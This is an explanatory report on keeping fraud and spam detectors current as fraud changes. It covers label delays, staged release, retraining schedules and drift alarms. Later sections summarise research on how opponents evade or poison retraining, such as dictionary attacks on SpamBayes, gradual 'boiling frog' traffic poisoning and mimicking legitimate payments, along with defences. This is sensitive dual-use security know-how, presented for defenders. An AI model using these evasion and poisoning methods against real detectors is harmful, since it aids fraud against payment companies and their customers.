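A retraining cycle begins with collecting labels, which may be missing or misleading. Fawcett and Provost waited two extra weeks before retrieving their data so that customers could report more of the fraud. They also found that a cell site recorded as zero seemed to be an excellent sign of fraud, because the refund process had overwritten that field in some fraudulent records. A model trained on this value would have done well in tests but been useless on live calls, which have not yet been refunded.

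The operator then chooses how far back the training data should go. If an operator confirms 300 frauds a month, a one-month window supplies 300 examples and a one-year window 3,600, but many of the older ones may involve tricks that fraudsters no longer use. Sadeghian and colleagues start the window at the estimated beginning of a change and wait to retrain until 70 per cent of the cases in it have labels. With their standard window of 2,700 cases, the new model may have only 1,890 labelled examples, though all come from after the change began.

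After training the model and setting its threshold, the operator tests it on cases more recent than its training data. The operator then usually runs it in shadow, where it scores live payments while the old model still makes the decisions. This reveals software faults and shows how many payments the new model would block. But it doesn't allow a full comparison of the two models, because payments that the old model blocks usually get no labels outside a holdout. The operator also can't see how fraudsters would respond to the new model, because it isn't yet deciding which payments to block.

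Engineers therefore release a new model to a small share of traffic first, a practice called canary deployment. In the system that Sadeghian and colleagues tested, the new model handles a fifth of cases until 300 of them have labels. It then handles all cases until another 600 have labels, while the old model runs in shadow. The new model permanently replaces the old one only if it does sufficiently better on the cases that exactly one of them gets right:

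z = (n₁ − n₀) / √(n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of cases that only the new model got right, and n₀ is the number that only the old one did. The system keeps the new model if z is at least 1 and otherwise restores the old one. With 25 such cases, z is exactly 1 if the new model got 15 of them right and 0.6 if it got 14. The test is lenient, since a new model only as good as the old one would pass about 16 per cent of the time.

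The system keeps the old model ready so that it can roll back quickly. It rolls back if the new model is clearly less accurate than the old one, if the incoming data look corrupted, or if the new model is less accurate than always predicting the most common answer. To use this system for fraud detection, an operator would have to change the last check, because it counts a missed fraud and a blocked customer as equally bad. Suppose a million payments include 1,000 frauds, and a detector catches 800 of them but wrongly blocks 999 legitimate payments. It makes 1,199 errors, whereas approving everything makes only 1,000, so the check would reject a useful detector.

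The operator has to wait for labels three times in this procedure: before training, during the partial release and during the full release. If labels take 30 days, at least 90 days pass between a change in fraud and the final decision to keep the new model. The operator can shorten this by replacing one of the release stages with shadow scoring or by relying on the labels that arrive early.

### Why a random test flatters a model

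A common way to test a model is to shuffle all the labelled cases, train on most of them and test on the rest. This works if future cases will resemble past ones. When the data drift, shuffling lets the model train on cases from the same period as the test cases, which it can never do once deployed.

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of frauds that use a trick it has seen in training and 30 per cent of those that use a new one. With six months of shuffled payments, nearly every trick appears in both the training and test data, so recall comes out at about 90 per cent. If the operator instead trains on January to May and tests on June, and a fifth of June's frauds use a new trick, recall is:

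0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

Shuffling also separates cases that belong together. If a fraudster makes 50 payments from one device and a random fifth of them go into the test data, the model trains on about 40 payments from that same device. Fawcett and Provost warned about this problem with days from the same cloned account, and kept all of each account's days in either the training or the test data. In their own earlier work, some of the hand-built methods had drawn on data that overlapped with the test data, and the combined hand-built detector did slightly worse once they separated the two. However, they divided the accounts at random instead of by date, so their published results don't measure how the detector would have done in the following months.

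A chronological test must also account for when labels arrived. If the test simulates training a model on 1 June, the model should not use a dispute that the cardholder filed on 20 June, even if the payment was in May. Sadeghian and colleagues' software checks that no calculation uses a label before it would have been available.

Even a chronologically ordered test can't show how fraudsters will respond to the new model. The model may do well on June's payments and then catch much less fraud in July.

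### Learning separately from recent and older labels

Card companies can get a few labels quickly by having investigators contact cardholders about the most suspicious payments. The remaining labels arrive much later. If a company trains one model on both kinds, the recent labels may have little influence on it. For example, if investigators check 100 payments a day, they produce 1,400 labels in two weeks, which is few compared with several hundred thousand older payments in the training data.

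Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) trained one model on investigators' recent feedback and another on the older, delayed labels, then averaged the two probabilities. If the first model gives a payment a 70 per cent chance of being fraudulent and the second gives 20 per cent, the combined score is 45 per cent. The feedback model therefore contributes half the weight to every score, however few labels the investigators have supplied.

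They tested the method on more than 75 million card payments from three years. They judged it by how many of the alerts sent to investigators each day were correct, since investigators can check only a few. Separate training gave more precise alerts than pooling all the labels.

One reason is that the two sets of labels describe different payments. Investigators see only the payments that the detector flags as risky, so their feedback is mostly about difficult cases. The older labels cover ordinary payments but may miss the latest fraud. In the experiment, the choice of model determined which payments received quick labels, but it did not affect the fraud itself because the payments had already been recorded.

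### Old tricks that return

Retraining a detector only on recent data can make it worse at catching old tricks. If it trains on the last 90 days and fraudsters dropped a trick 100 days ago, the training data contain no examples of that trick. The trick's features may now appear only in legitimate payments, so the new model treats them as safe. Dalvi's simulated spammer exploited this by returning to words it had stopped using.

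Old tricks can return even if nobody plans it. Bolton and Hand point out that new criminals constantly enter the field without knowing which methods detectors already catch, so operators should keep their earlier detection tools alongside the latest ones. An old type of fraud may be rare because a rule blocks it, in which case it would be a mistake to remove the rule because it rarely catches anything.

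Keeping every old detector, however, can block more legitimate payments. If each of five detectors wrongly blocks a different 0.1 per cent of them, together they block 0.5 per cent. Operators can instead store old fraud examples and include some in each training set, or test each new model on old tricks before releasing it. The examples and the tests both need occasional review, because honest customers may have started to do what only fraudsters did before.

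The filter that Sculley and Wachman tested had a partial safeguard against forgetting old spam. When a message left the training window, the filter stopped adjusting that message's contribution to the model but did not remove it. Old spam continued to affect the score until newer messages outweighed it, whereas a model trained from scratch on the window would lose that influence at once.

### Schedules and alarms

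An operator can retrain at fixed intervals or wait for a sign that the detector has got worse. Dasari found that waiting often wasted retrainings, although it seems more efficient. He ran 3,933 simulations with limits of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream. One type of alarm went off when the recent error rate exceeded a set level, and the other used ADWIN, a statistical test that compares the error rate in older and newer parts of a window.

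In the main artificial test, each stream had 10,000 cases and the change began halfway through. The model stayed fixed between retrainings, and the table gives its accuracy after the change began:

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-rate alarm | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
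| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule worked better than retraining after an alarm when the data changed once, whether suddenly or gradually. When the data switched back and forth every 1,000 cases, the alarms did slightly better because they responded soon after each switch, but that difference could be due to chance. The schedule and the error-rate alarm were both least accurate when the data kept switching, which is the pattern most like a fraudster returning to old tricks.

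The error-rate alarm failed mainly because it went off too early, using between 66 and 77 per cent of its retrainings before anything had changed. Dasari had set it to go off when more than 27 per cent of the last 200 predictions were wrong, while the normal error rate was 23.8 per cent. With only 200 predictions, chance alone moves the observed rate by about 3 points either way, so such an alarm will often go off when nothing has changed. ADWIN, by contrast, missed most gradual changes.

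Another result suggests that the problem was more the alarm's setting than the use of an alarm. After a sudden change, the error-rate policy was 49.3 per cent accurate when retraining was quick and 71.7 per cent accurate when it was slow. The simulation ignored new alarms during retraining, so slow retraining stopped the policy from using up its allowance early. With that pause, it did about as well as the schedule. A sensible compromise is to retrain on a schedule and let an alarm trigger an extra retraining, with a minimum wait between retrainings. Dasari proposes a similar combination but didn't test it.

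A schedule can also call for retraining more often than the system can manage. One system was due to retrain every 500 cases, but 520 cases arrived before each retraining finished, so it had to skip every second one.

The schedule also did better on network traffic recordings and loan data, though the evidence is weaker because there were only three versions of each stream. Dasari had hoped to use a public set of about 590,000 online payments, but it failed his entry checks, so his main results include no payment fraud. Nearly half of the set's features had shifted by the second half of the data, but the model did not consistently get worse. In the trial on these payments, ADWIN used up its entire allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings, which is a warning about using this kind of alarm when fraud is rare.

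None of these policies mattered when the model was adjusted slightly after every case. Its accuracy on the artificial streams was about 77 per cent whether or not Dasari ever fully retrained it. That result depended on receiving every label immediately, which payment companies can't do. Constant updating also lets false labels planted by an opponent affect the model sooner.

### What a retraining is worth

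Dasari limited the number of retrainings, while Sadeghian and colleagues counted each one as equivalent to a set number of wrong predictions. They compared policies on 13 data streams, eight recorded and five with artificial changes, and delayed each label by 800 cases. When a retraining counted as one error, retraining every 2,700 cases worked best on seven streams and retraining after an ADWIN alarm worked best on five. The remaining stream, a set of poker hands, hardly changed, and 379 scheduled retrainings brought no benefit.

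In their results, the value of retraining varied widely between data streams. On a stream of electricity prices, 16 scheduled retrainings prevented about 740 errors compared with never retraining, or about 46 each. On a stream from an insect sensor with recurring changes, 167 retrainings prevented about 167,000 errors, or 1,000 each. If a retraining had to prevent 200 errors to be worthwhile, the same schedule would be wasteful on the first stream but easily justified on the second.

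The cautious system with staged release and rollback did not come first on any stream when the penalty for retraining was low. Removing staged release improved its results on 11 of the 13 streams because good new models were deployed sooner. The full system became more competitive as the penalty rose, and it beat the fixed schedule on six streams when each retraining counted as 100 errors. But the experiment treated all errors as equally bad and measured average results. A payment company may reasonably accept slower releases to avoid a bad model that blocks thousands of customers on a busy day.

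A simple calculation helps to choose an interval. Suppose daily losses rise by an amount *a* for each day that passes after retraining, and each retraining costs *C*. If the operator retrains every *T* days, the average daily cost is:

C/T + aT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2C/a). For example, if losses rise by €160 a day and a retraining costs €2,000, the best interval is five days:

| Interval | Average daily cost |
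|---|---|
| 1 day | €2,080 |
| 5 days | €800 |
| 7 days | €846 |
| 30 days | €2,467 |

Retraining weekly costs only slightly more than retraining at the optimal interval, so an operator doesn't need to know the exact rate. But being wrong by a factor of five or six in either direction is expensive.

Late labels add a cost that more frequent retraining can't remove. If labels arrive after 30 days, even a model trained this morning has learned only from fraud at least a month old. In the example, that adds 30 × €160, or €4,800 a day, however often the model is retrained. Getting labels five days sooner would save €800 a day, as much as the best retraining schedule costs in total. An operator who already retrains weekly will therefore often gain more from faster investigations than from retraining daily.

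The calculation assumes that fraud changes at a steady pace whatever the operator does. The experiments by Dasari and by Sadeghian and colleagues share this weakness, because their changes came from recorded data or began at points the researchers had chosen. If fraudsters look for a new trick each time a new model blocks their current one, frequent retraining makes losses rise faster after each release, and the best interval can't be calculated from past losses alone.

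Operators can also use a newer model to correct some earlier decisions. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, simulated this by rescoring cases whose labels had not yet arrived. They compared 15 learning methods on six artificial and six recorded data streams, including one of card payments. On the artificial streams, rescoring improved every oversampling method tested. At the longest label delay, it raised their main measure, which combines recall on both classes on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.10 to 0.14. On the recorded streams, rescoring helped only where the data were changing.

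They also tested oversampling, which gives the model extra copies or artificial examples of rare cases such as fraud. Adding it to rescoring made a detectable difference in only one configuration of the recorded data. They warn that when labels are late, these extra examples resemble old fraud and can reinforce an outdated model. Rescoring a payment can't undo an approval, but a shop that hasn't shipped the goods can still cancel the order.

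## Can opponents attack the retraining process itself?

Opponents can attack retraining in three ways. They can change their behaviour so subtly that no alarm prompts the operator to retrain. They can poison the training data, so that the next detector is worse than the last. Or they can imitate legitimate customers so closely that the data contain no difference for a new model to learn. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, or from related fields such as network security, so it is stronger evidence of what opponents could do than of how often they do it.

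### Avoiding the cases a model is unsure of

An operator without recent labels can watch how often the model's predictions are uncertain. If more cases than usual fall close to the boundary between fraudulent and legitimate, a new kind of case may have appeared. Sethi and Kantardzic designed an alarm of this kind and later tested whether an opponent could get past it. The alarm used 50 simple models, each trained on a random half of the features, and went off when the models gave conflicting predictions for more cases than before.

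The simulated opponent sent test cases to the detector and kept the accepted ones. It then trained its own group of models on the detector's outputs and discarded any accepted case on which those models were less than 80 per cent confident. The remaining cases looked legitimate in many features at once, and the opponent built its attack from variations on them.

Each stream contained 20,000 cases, half of them malicious. Probing began after 1,000 cases and the attack after 10,000. The researchers used data on phishing web pages, on mouse movements by people and bots, and on handwritten digits, along with an artificial dataset. The table shows average accuracy over the whole stream:

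| Data | No retraining | Uncertainty alarm | Hidden second model | Every case labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Artificial data | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |

The uncertainty alarm missed the attack on all four datasets, so it was no better than never retraining. The averages understate the damage because they include the 10,000 cases before the attack. If the phishing detector was 94 per cent accurate before the attack, an overall accuracy of 68.5 per cent means it was only 43 per cent accurate afterwards. It still recognised most legitimate pages but accepted nearly all the malicious ones.

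The alarm did slightly better in a longer test, in which the opponent attacked five times and adapted to each new detector. It caught two of the five attacks on the phishing and digit data but none on the other two datasets.

### A second model that opponents can't probe

The hidden-model column in the table shows the results of a design that Sethi and Kantardzic proposed in response. The design divides the features between two models. The first makes every decision. The second scores the same cases, but its scores never affect what happens to them, so an opponent who sends test cases learns nothing about it.

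To make both models reasonably accurate, the software ranks the features by how well they separate the classes and deals them out alternately, like cards. An opponent who has learned to satisfy the first model will probably get some of the second model's features wrong. The two models then disagree, and the system tracks how often this happens:

Dₜ = λDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)dₜ

Here dₜ is 1 if the models disagree about case *t* and 0 otherwise. With λ = 499/500, the running average Dₜ mostly reflects the last several hundred cases. The alarm goes off when the average moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level.

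Suppose the models normally disagree about 4 per cent of cases, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the alarm level is therefore 7 per cent. If an attack raises disagreement to 40 per cent, the average passes 7 per cent after about 44 cases. The operator then labels the next 500 cases, checks that accuracy has fallen and retrains both models. One alarm in 20,000 cases therefore requires labels for 2.5 per cent of them, as in all four hidden-model results above.

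After an attack, the operator can keep the same division of features or reassign them. Reassigning them gave more accurate models on three of the four datasets. But it also moves hidden features into the model that opponents can probe, so an opponent who kept records over several rounds could eventually learn about all of them. Sethi and Kantardzic knew of no documented attack of this kind, but they advise operators to keep the old division as long as it works. They also recommend hiding 25 to 50 per cent of the important features. Hiding only 10 per cent hardly affected accuracy but caused false alarms on two datasets.

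The comparison gave the hidden model one advantage. The simulated opponent discarded cases on which a group of models disagreed, and such disagreement is what triggers the uncertainty alarm, but it had no strategy against a hidden model. The datasets were also small, with between 500 and 11,055 original cases, and the operator got labels immediately on request, whereas a payment company may wait weeks for them.

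The equal numbers of malicious and legitimate cases matter most. If only 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and the two models disagree about every disguised fraud, overall disagreement rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. In the example above, the alarm goes off only if disagreement rises by 3 points, so the design as tested would probably miss the attack.

Sethi and Kantardzic did run some tests with fewer malicious cases. After an alarm, the operator could label only some of the cases, and took up to half of these from cases on which the models disagreed. When 5 per cent of cases were malicious and the operator labelled 5 per cent of the batch, choosing at random produced a training set that was 4 per cent malicious. Choosing by disagreement raised this to 48 per cent, and the F-measure, which combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are malicious, rose from 0.66 to 0.84.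 This is a useful way to use investigators' time, but the test used only the artificial data, where the two classes were very far apart, and 5 per cent is still 50 times the fraud rate of 1 in 1,000.

### When retraining has nothing to learn

Sethi and Kantardzic also wanted to prevent what Alex Kantchelian and others called "data nullification" in 2013. In this attack, opponents learn enough about legitimate cases to imitate them perfectly. Retraining then fails even with correct and immediate labels. If 5 fraudulent payments and 1,000 honest ones have identical features, any detector has to treat all 1,005 the same way. The operator can only recover by finding a new feature that distinguishes the fraudulent payments from the honest ones.

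A detector that checks every feature separating fraud from honest payments can leave the operator unable to find new fraud to retrain on. Suppose honest customers have old accounts and deliver to the cardholder's address, while fraudsters use new accounts and other addresses. If the detector requires both an old account and the cardholder's address, a fraudster who keeps trying will discover both requirements, and his successful payments will look exactly like honest ones. If it requires only an old account, he gets through sooner but has no reason to change the delivery address. The operator can then find his payments by their addresses and train a new model on them.

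Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that researchers focus too much on making detectors hard to evade. A strict detector accepts only a narrow range of cases as legitimate. This delays the first successful attack, but anyone who succeeds has learned precisely what a legitimate case looks like. They would accept somewhat easier evasion in return for attacks that an operator can detect and learn from.

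This is a reasonable trade for an operator who can respond within hours, but much less attractive when labels take months, because the easier evasion costs money throughout that time. The argument also assumes that opponents learn what legitimate cases look like only by probing. A fraudster who takes over a customer's account inherits its genuine history, so he can match hidden features without knowing that the model checks them. Hidden features then help only where the fraud requires him to act differently from the owner, for instance by having goods delivered somewhere else.

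### Poisoning a spam filter

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes poisoning attacks meant to get the opponent's own cases through from those meant to make the detector block so many legitimate cases that people stop using it.

In experiments from 2008, several of the same researchers did the latter to SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores words much as Graham's did. The attacker sends messages containing a large part of the dictionary. The attack needs no false labels, because the recipient correctly marks these messages as spam and the filter retrains on them. The filter then treats ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. If the recipient turns it off in frustration, the spammer's advertisements arrive too.

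Rare words are the weak point. Suppose a filter has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a surname appears in two of the legitimate ones and none of the spam. Under Graham's formula, its spam probability is zero. If 100 attack messages containing the surname join the spam, this becomes:

(100/5,100) / (100/5,100 + 2/5,000) = 0.98

The estimated spam probability of a common word that appears in 2,500 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages rises only from 0.29 to 0.30. SpamBayes smooths its estimates, so its figures would differ, but it has the same weakness. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate message, but most messages contain several rare words.

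Huang and colleagues report tests that began with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and in which attack mail made up as much as 10 per cent of the training set. The attacks were highly effective even at a small percentage, and an attacker who knew only the victim's language could make the filter unusable. An attacker who also knew which words were common in email could do as much damage with a smaller dictionary.

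They also tested an attack on a single expected message, such as an order that a dishonest business wanted to keep from a competitor. The attacker guessed each word of the message correctly half the time and put the guesses into spam. The attack was also highly effective in tests with 200 target messages and an inbox of 5,000.

These results apply most directly to a personal filter with a small training set. One per cent of 10,000 messages is 100 emails, which cost almost nothing to send. If a payment company trains on 30 million payments, an opponent would need 300,000 payments to control the same share, and each would require a working card and some money. But the opponent might need far fewer to distort what the model learns about fraud. If 1 in 1,000 of those payments is fraudulent, the company has only 30,000 examples of fraud, and 300 planted ones would be about 1 per cent of them.

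### Small steps through weekly retraining

Frequent retraining can help a patient opponent. Huang and colleagues describe experiments on a detector that looked for sudden floods of traffic meant to disable a service on a large computer network. Each week, the researchers removed everything the current detector had flagged from the previous week's data, then retrained the detector on the rest to recognize normal traffic.

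The simulated attacker added junk traffic during training so that the detector would accept more variation on the route he planned to attack. In one version he did this for a single week, increasing traffic on the network's links by an average of 10 per cent. The detector then missed 28 per cent of attacks, up from 3.67 per cent, even though the attacker could see traffic only where he added the junk.

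In another version, which the researchers called "boiling frog" poisoning, the attacker began with a little junk traffic and added more each week. Removing flagged data gave limited protection because each week's detector missed much of the slightly larger amount, and the next detector was then trained on it as normal traffic. The researchers tried weekly increases of 1, 2, 5 and 15 per cent. The two faster schedules substantially raised the number of missed attacks within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

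The slower schedules are hard to notice because the detector compares each week only with the one before. At 5 per cent a week, junk traffic grows to more than three and a half times its original volume in six months, although no single week looks unusual. An operator who also compares the present with a fixed period six months ago will catch slow poisoning, but will also flag honest customers whose habits have gradually changed.

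A related defence is to keep all the old data. Huang and colleagues cite their earlier result for a simple detector that flags cases far from the average of everything it has seen. If the detector never discards a case, the number of cases an attacker has to plant grows exponentially with the distance he wants to move that average. But genuine changes in the data then have just as little effect on the average. A detector trained on a short window of recent data adapts quickly to both new fraud and planted cases, so an operator should consider both when choosing the window's length.

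Fraud detectors face the same feedback, because the current model's decisions affect which payments get labels for training the next model. A holdout weakens this link.

### False votes and missing disputes

Opponents who can supply labels can attack retraining more directly. Fawcett noted that spammers vote that their own messages are legitimate. Huang and colleagues thought users were unlikely to deliberately mislabel mail in a personal filter, since doing so would harm only themselves. They added that this changes dramatically for web-based email, where many users may be malicious, but left the problem for later research.

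An email provider can reply by giving more weight to people whose past votes proved correct. If voters make mistakes independently, the best weight for one who is right with probability *p* is:

w = ln [p / (1 − p)]

A recipient who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2. A new account can start with an assumed accuracy of 50 per cent, which gives it a weight of zero. Suppose 60 such recipients report a message as spam and 200 of the spammer's new accounts vote that it is legitimate. A simple count is 200 to 60 for legitimate, but the weighted count is 132 to 0 for spam.

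The spammer can respond by building a reputation for his accounts. If they vote honestly on other people's spam until they seem to be right 70 per cent of the time, each has a weight of 0.85. The 200 accounts then have a combined weight of 169, which is enough to outvote the recipients again. The formula fails here because one person controls all 200 votes, so they are not independent.

The provider can counter this by limiting each source's influence. If it can trace the 200 accounts to ten groups that signed up together, and counts each group as one voter, the spammer's total falls to about 8. The limit can also reduce the influence of honest people, for instance when a thousand students share one university network. The defense depends on how well the provider can tell which accounts belong together, so the spammer will next try to make his accounts look unrelated.

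To score reputation, the provider also has to know which past votes were correct. If it judges them by the majority, a large enough group of false accounts can make itself look reliable. Having staff check a random sample of votes avoids this, and the sample can be small because each check adds to the record of every account that voted on the same message.

When nobody disputes a fraudulent payment, it is wrongly labelled legitimate in the training data. Suppose 1,000 disguised frauds and 1,000 honest payments share the same features, so the true risk is 50 per cent. If cardholders dispute only 300 of the frauds, the measured risk is 15 per cent, and an operator who blocks everything above 20 per cent will allow all 2,000 payments. A fraudster who keeps his charges small enough to be overlooked therefore poisons the next model, even if he does not intend to. Reviewing a random sample of allowed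 payments corrects this error, but weighting reporters does not, because nobody has reported these frauds.

### Testing data before training on it

An operator can also test how a new example affects the model before adding it to the training data. Huang and colleagues describe a method called Reject On Negative Impact, which trains one filter on a trusted set of messages and another on the same set plus the message under test. Both filters then classify a separate set of labeled messages. If the added message causes substantially more errors, the operator permanently excludes it from training.

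The method rejected every dictionary message in the SpamBayes experiments. Each message's effect was more than five standard deviations from the median.

The method also changed how the filter classified ordinary mail. After training on 1,000 unscreened messages, the filter correctly classified 98 per cent of legitimate mail and 80 per cent of spam. When the method removed the messages it rejected before training, the figures were 95 and 87 per cent. Huang and colleagues call the effect minor, but the screened filter did worse if a lost legitimate message is ten times as bad as a missed spam message, as Fawcett assumed. With that weighting, the errors for 100 messages of each kind rise from 40 to 63. The real difference may be smaller, because SpamBayes also has an "unsure" category, and a message placed there is not necessarily lost.

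Testing messages one at a time can catch an attack in which each message does visible damage. A patient opponent could instead spread the damage over thousands of messages that each seem harmless. An operator can test whole batches from one source to catch this. The attack on one expected message might also pass the test, since it hardly affects other messages and the test set may contain nothing similar. To catch it, the operator would have to guess which message is the target.

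The researchers instead changed how the network detector learned. The original method used directions in which traffic had a high variance. Variance squares each deviation, so a few extreme values can dominate it. The replacement used the median deviation. If five deviations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, their average is 22 but their median is 3, and raising the 100 to 1,000 doesn't change the median. Using the median substantially reduced the influence of planted traffic. It is less suitable for fraud detection, where the rare and extreme cases are often the ones the operator needs to learn from.

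### Telling planted drift from real drift

Retraining a detector after a drift alarm gives opponents another way to attack it, because they can plant data that sets off the alarm. Korycki and Krawczyk, in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe three ways planted data can do harm. The operator may retrain on false data when nothing has changed. During a real change, contradictory data may slow the new model's learning. If staff can label only a few cases, they may use up their time on planted ones.

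They tested this on 12 data streams, six artificial and six recorded. Two of the recorded streams concerned network attacks, but none concerned payments or spam. In one experiment they gave 5 to 25 per cent of cases a random wrong label. In another they planted 10 to 100 groups of 250 cases, each forming a consistent false pattern.

The planted groups did more damage, although they amounted to at most 25,000 cases in streams of 1 million to 9.6 million, or no more than 2.5 per cent. Korycki and Krawczyk report that with each of the five standard drift alarms, the model eventually did worse than random guessing. Wrong labels in a quarter of the data did less harm because random errors partly cancel out, while a model can learn a consistent false pattern. An operator who measures only the overall rate of label errors could therefore miss the more dangerous attack.

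Their own alarm is a small neural network that learns to compress recent cases and reconstruct them. It signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. To resist poisoning, it limits how much unusual cases can affect its training and ignores features that seem corrupted. The limit helped more against individual wrong labels, while ignoring features helped more against planted groups. The complete method did better than the five standard alarms on every stream, even when only 5 per cent of cases had labels.

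Korycki and Krawczyk's method assumes that real drift will become more and more common in the stream, while planted data will remain a small share and may come and go. This assumption fits fraud badly, because new fraud is also a small share of payments and often comes in bursts. An alarm that treats rare, temporary patterns as poison might therefore miss the fraud it should detect. Korycki and Krawczyk's simulated attacks also didn't adapt to the alarm, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it.

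Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) gave the attacker a harder task in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, which covers malware rather than fraud. To succeed, a malicious file had to fool the detector and also stay out of the 500 files that a separate drift alarm ranked as most unusual, which analysts inspected. The attacker knew a random 10 per cent of the original training data and practised on substitute models.

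Larger disguises sometimes made the attacker less successful. They could fail against an alarm that measured how far a file was from known examples, because they produced feature values unlike anything in the training data. They could still work against an alarm based on distance from the boundary between harmful and harmless files, because that alarm did not flag a file deep inside the harmless region, however strange it was. The uncertainty alarm that Sethi and Kantardzic tested has a similar weakness, since it also responds only to doubtful cases.

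Yang and colleagues also planted harmless files containing a pattern that the attacker later added to harmful ones. All the labels were correct, so checking them would not have exposed the attack. Here too, planting more of these files could make the attack less successful. With many planted files to tell apart, the drift alarm learned to place files with the pattern away from ordinary harmless ones, where it was more likely to flag them.

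This is encouraging for operators who use a drift alarm alongside a detector, because an attacker has to get a change past two models that respond to it differently. But the 500 inspected files amounted to 8 to 12 per cent of a month's files in the two datasets. A company that handles a million payments a day would have to review at least 80,000 a day to match that share.

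## What makes a defence last longer?

A defence lasts longer when opponents are slow to notice it and have to spend a lot to get around it. Facebook designed its abuse detection with both aims in mind. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a system that checked every action on the site, about 25 billion a day.

### The four phases of an attack

Stein and colleagues divide the contest between an attacker and a detector into a repeating cycle:

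- **Attack.** The operator hasn't noticed the attack, so only the attacker's resources and the site's general limits on activity hold it back.
- **Detect.** The operator has noticed the attack but is still preparing a response, for instance by training a model.
- **Defence.** The response works, and the attacker hasn't noticed it yet.
- **Mutate.** The attacker has noticed the response and is looking for a way around it.

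The attacker is winning during the first two phases and the defender during the last two, although how long the attacker needs to find a new method depends largely on his own ingenuity.

The defender tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. Suppose an attack works for 8 hours and then fails for 16 before the attacker finds a new version, so he makes money a third of the time. If the defender halves the first period and doubles the second, the attack works for 4 hours in every 36, or 11 per cent of the time. The attacker then pays for new versions less often, but each one earns him half as much. Stein and colleagues aim to make attacks unprofitable in this way, because they don't expect to make them impossible.

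### The phishing attack and the case for speed

In one attack on Facebook, a phisher used a few accounts to send messages that linked to a fake page. Some recipients entered their passwords there, and the phisher used their accounts to send more messages. Within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. The system detected it in hour 8 and responded immediately. It then improved the response and returned the accounts to their owners, and the number of messages fell as the phisher ran out of accounts.

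Early detection is especially valuable against attacks that spread exponentially. If a phisher starts with 50 accounts and doubles the number every hour, he has 3,200 after six hours and 12,800 after eight.

Stein and colleagues argue that a quick response can be better than an accurate one. They compare a 2 per cent false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, with a 1 per cent rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. The quick response harms 20 people by mistake and the slower one harms 1,000. By this reasoning, waiting a day to halve the false-positive rate harms more people if the number of affected users more than doubles in that day.

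The comparison leaves out the victims of the attack. Including them would strengthen the argument, since waiting exposes another 99,000 people. But the comparison also counts false positives only among the users the attack affects, whereas a hurried rule may apply to everybody. A rule that covers 10 million people and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of them harms 10,000, and it keeps harming people if nobody removes it after the attack. False positives also differ in severity, because an extra login check takes a minute while a disabled account can cut somebody off from their friends. A sensible operator would therefore respond quickly but mildly, then replace the first rule with a better one.

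### Updating models without stopping the system

Facebook's engineers built the system so they could replace rules and models while it was running. Previously, to add a feature, they had to write, review and test code, then copy it to thousands of machines. They created a small programming language, FXL, in which staff could define features and rules. The system checked each definition for errors and loaded it without restarting. One example rule moved a message to the spam folder if it contained a link, scored above 0.41 on a model for fake accounts and scored above 0.74 on a model for bad links.

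The features updated at three speeds. Simple counts, such as how often people had posted a link in the past hour, took 10 to 15 milliseconds to update. More complicated records about links and internet addresses took 5 to 10 seconds. Calculations over a whole day's activity, such as how many different people had posted a link, took up to a day. The fast features help detect an attack early, while the slow ones are harder for attackers to work around because they summarise more of the site's activity.

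Software could not remove every delay in responding to attacks. An engineer who joined an anti-spam team at Facebook in 2011 recalled that attackers often reacted quickly to new protection, sometimes within hours, and that they usually started attacks on Friday night, when the staff had gone home. The team relied on automatic monitoring to notice attacks at those times, using signs such as declined friend requests.

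### Features that are expensive to change

A defence lasts longer if it uses features that are hard for attackers to change, as the game models also predict. *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011) summarises the costs from a phisher's point of view: "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" When Facebook filtered phishing messages by their wording, attackers inserted punctuation and images. When Facebook added features based on IP addresses, attackers had to send their messages through proxies (computers that relay traffic) and botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

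A feature that is hard for attackers to fake may not stay that way. Facebook's earlier phishing detectors relied heavily on where people logged in from, and attackers bought or built the means to disguise their location. Attackers who use malware on a victim's own computer don't need to do this, because they log in from the victim's IP address.

Phone verification has the same weakness. A website sends a code to a phone number to confirm that a real phone is behind each new account, but sellers now supply these codes. According to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*, a code for a Facebook account costs an average of eight US cents. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, who collected a year of these prices, found that codes for American and British numbers were almost as cheap as those for Russian ones. Codes for Japanese and Australian numbers were expensive, which the researchers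 attribute to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. The strength of a platform's verification therefore depends on the rules for buying a phone number in the cheapest country it accepts.

Even a low cost can matter if the operator catches fake accounts early. Suppose an account costs 12 cents in total and earns its owner 3 cents a day. The owner breaks even after four days but loses half the money if the account lasts only two. Stein and colleagues likewise measure a fake account's value over its lifetime, so early removal reduces how much an attacker can sensibly invest in each account.

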